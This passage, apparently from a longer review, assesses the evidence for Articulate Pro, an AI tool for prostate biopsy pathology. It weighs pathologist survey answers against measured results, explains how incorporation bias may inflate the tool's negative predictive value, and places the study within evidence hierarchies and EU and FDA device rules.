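|---|---|---|
| Future use | All would use the AI, seven of them for every case | At least two of the hospitals adopted it for routine use |
| Negative results | Rated the most useful output, for supporting a benign diagnosis | 80% correct in phase 3, 95% in phase 4 |
| Extra stains | One thought AI might reduce them, six were neutral | Fell from 36% to 21% of cases |
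| Saving time | Six saw potential | Clearly faster turnaround at one hospital of three |
| Influence on grading | Three were concerned, three were not, two were neutral | No significant change in the overall pattern of grades |
| Second opinions | One thought AI might increase them, four disagreed, three were neutral | 8.3% of cases before and 5.7% after at hospital A, not a significant difference |

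Unanimity among eight people is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a proportion *p* of all pathologists would use the AI, the chance that eight randomly chosen ones would all say yes is *p*⁸. The lower limit of the exact 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which this chance is 2.5%:

*p* = 0.025^(1/8) = 0.63

The result would therefore be compatible with a true share as low as 63%, even if the eight were a random sample. Within the study, including the three who did not answer could lower the share to 8 of 11, or 73%. Adoption by the hospitals is better evidence of acceptance than the survey, but it reflects the hospitals' decisions and doesn't show how often individual pathologists open the AI results.

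The answers about stains are not really wrong, since six of the eight respondents expressed no opinion. The change may also have been hard to notice. Someone who reports 20 prostate biopsies a month would have gone from about seven cases with extra stains to about four, and the number would have varied a lot from month to month. Laboratory records are a much better source than memory for measuring such a change.

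The three pathologists who were worried about grading could be right despite the measurement. If the AI moves ten patients from Grade Group 2 to 3 and ten others from 3 to 2, 20 patients have a different grade but the overall pattern of grades stays the same. In *Influence of artificial intelligence assistance on Gleason grading*, a Dutch study of the same product, the Grade Group with AI differed from the one without it in 30 of 182 biopsy entries that contained tumour. Six of those 30 differed by two groups.

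A non-significant test also doesn't prove that the overall pattern stayed the same. At hospital A, the share of cancers in Grade Group 3 fell from 23% to 14%, while the test across all five groups gave a *p*-value of 0.12. This was the largest change in any group at any hospital, so it may be due to chance. The rate at which pathologists choose the AI's grade would be more informative. In phase 3, before seeing the AI's grade, they had chosen the same one in 64% of cancers at hospital A and 51% at hospital B. A much higher figure in phase 4 would suggest that the AI was influencing them, whether for better or worse.

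The researchers said they would publish the full survey in a separate article, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. They collected 72 responses at various stages, so the article might show whether opinions changed with experience. Two related publications do not replace it. In *Everyday Diagnostic Work in the Histopathology Lab*, Procter, Rouncefield and colleagues (2024) observed pathologists at work and explored what they expected of AI. *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance* covers patients and doctors other than pathologists, using new questionnaires because the researchers found no suitable validated ones.

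### Negative results and a reference standard that includes the AI

The pathologists' opinions and the measured results appear to conflict most over negative results. All eight pathologists were confident that tissue the AI had not flagged would be benign in most cases, but the negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, was only 77% at hospital A and 83% at hospital B in phase 3. The Articulate Pro researchers also note this contrast.

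Much of the apparent gap between the survey answers and the clinical results disappears on closer inspection. The AI gave 54 negative results in phase 3, and the final diagnosis was benign in 43 cases, ASAP in nine and cancer in two. The developers had not trained the software to identify ASAP as a separate category, and pathologists often disagree about it. If only cancer counts as a missed diagnosis, 52 of the 54 negative results (96%) were correct. The survey statement also referred only to "the majority of the cases", and 77% is still a majority.

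Negative predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. At hospital A, 211 of the 250 patients in phase 3 had cancer or ASAP. The AI missed seven of them and correctly cleared 23 of the 39 benign cases, so 23 of its 30 negative results (77%) were right. If half of the 250 patients had had cancer or ASAP, the AI would have given about 74 correct negative results and four wrong ones at the same error rates, a negative predictive value of 95%.

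The phase 4 figures look much better but are harder to trust. At hospitals A and B combined, the negative predictive value rose from 80% in phase 3 to 98% in phase 4. Specificity, the share of benign cases that the AI left unflagged, rose from 66% to 87%. The researchers think specificity most likely varied because there were few benign cases. But chance alone would rarely produce differences this large in the combined figures, and the paper reports no change to the software.

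The way the pathologists reached the final diagnosis, which was the reference standard for judging the AI, did change. In phase 4 they could look at the AI's result before making up their minds. Suppose ten biopsies contain a doubtful area that the AI doesn't flag. Pathologists working alone might call six of them ASAP, which would count as six misses. If the AI's negative results reassure them and they call only two ASAP, the AI appears to have missed only two, although it has performed exactly as before. Statisticians call this incorporation bias, because the reference standard incorporates the result of the test being judged.

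Phase 3 has a milder form of the problem. The pathologists made their own diagnoses first, but then reviewed mainly the cases where they and the AI disagreed, so an error they shared would usually have gone unnoticed.

Incorporation bias also makes it hard to tell whether ordering fewer stains was safe. If automation bias led pathologists to accept the AI's negative results too readily, they would order fewer stains and record fewer cancers that the AI had missed. Both figures would improve even though patients were worse off. There is no direct evidence that this happened. The final reports in phase 4 include no cancers that the AI had missed, compared with two in phase 3, but chance could easily explain such a small difference.

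The researchers did not use expert panels because these would have delayed patients' results, but a panel could still re-examine the stored slides. The AI gave only 120 negative results in phase 4. If experts who did not know the AI's results reviewed all 120 cases, with extra stains where needed, and found no cancer, the true rate of missed cancers among negative results would probably be below about 3%.

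### Six levels of evidence

In 1991, Fryback and Thornbury proposed a six-level hierarchy for judging medical imaging, which researchers have since adapted for AI. Evans and Snead (2024), in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*, recommend applying it to pathology, because figures such as sensitivity show how many errors a tool makes but not what happens to the patients. Snead is also an author of the Articulate Pro paper, which claims to cover the first four levels:

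| Level | Question | Evidence from Articulate Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical efficacy | Does the software work reliably? | Problems with the AI platform excluded 14 of 1,660 cases |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | How accurate is the software alone? | Sensitivity of 95% to 100%, judged against final reports made with AI |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does it change the pathologist's diagnosis? | 21 of 386 reports changed |
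| 4. Therapeutic efficacy | Does it change the patient's management? | Five of the 21 changed reports could have done so |
| 5. Patient outcomes | Do patients live longer or better? | Not measured |
| 6. Societal efficacy | Is it worth the cost to society? | Cost analysis to follow |

*Beyond Accuracy*, a review of tests for infectious diseases, explains that success at one level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. An accurate program changes nothing if pathologists ignore it, a corrected grade may not alter the treatment, and a change of treatment may not help the patient. One man in the study began regular monitoring after a small Grade Group 1 cancer was found, but nobody knows whether he will benefit. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* makes the same point about scans, where researchers often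 assume that better accuracy will improve patients' health.

Few AI products have evidence at the higher levels. *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review by van Leeuwen and colleagues, examined 100 products on the European market. Evans and Snead report that 64 had no peer-reviewed evidence and only 18 had any at level 3 or above. By this standard, Articulate Pro is unusually thorough. But *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* concludes that research on AI for prostate pathology supports evaluating it under supervision more than it supports assuming that it is useful everywhere.

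No level in Evans and Snead's version covers whether users like the tool. Their opinions still matter, because a tool can't improve a diagnosis if pathologists refuse to use it. An explanation could begin to benefit patients at level 3 at the earliest. Researchers would have to show that the explanation changes diagnoses, and that more of the changes are right than wrong.

### Usability and performance in device rules

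Regulators also distinguish between whether people can use a device properly and whether it gives clinically valid results. Plass and colleagues describe three kinds of performance evidence that European Union regulation requires from makers of diagnostic software. Scientific validity means the output has a proven link to the disease. Analytical performance means the software reliably produces the right output, including with different stains and scanners. Clinical performance means the software works when medical experts use it for diagnosis. Plass and colleagues argue that studies of clinical performance should also test the interface and its explanations. The regulation's general safety requirements cover mistakes in use. Makers must reduce risks from a device's design and working environment, and take account of users' knowledge and training.

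The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate guidance on human factors, which advises makers to watch representative users, generally at least 15 from each user group, carry out critical tasks under realistic conditions and to look for errors that could cause serious harm. Evidence of accuracy comes from other studies. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, the trials of diagnostic tests that companies submit to the FDA mostly address the first two levels of the hierarchy, which may not be enough to persuade insurers to pay.

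Finding usability problems and measuring missed cancers require different studies. Fifteen pathologists trying out the skin cancer reporting tool would almost certainly have discovered that its "X" confirmed an entry instead of deleting it, but they could not have shown whether the tool changed how often cancers were missed, which would take hundreds of diagnoses. A high satisfaction score would not reveal the confusing button or a change in missed cancers.

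Evidence about a tool also applies only to how people used it. The FDA authorised Paige Prostate's cancer detection as a second reader, used after the pathologist's own diagnosis. Phase 3 resembled this, but the reduction in stains came from phase 4, when pathologists could consult the AI from the start. A hospital whose pathologists order all stains before opening the AI results, as in phase 3, is unlikely to see the same reduction.
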